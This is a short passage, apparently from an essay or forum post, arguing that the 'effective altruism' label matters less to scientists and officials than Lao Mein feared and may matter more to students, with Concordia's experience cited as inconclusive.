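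The "effective altruism" label therefore probably matters less than Lao Mein feared, at least among scientists and officials. It may matter more to students, who would have to join a group with that name and explain it to their families. Concordia's experience can't settle the question, because Concordia never used the label to recruit.
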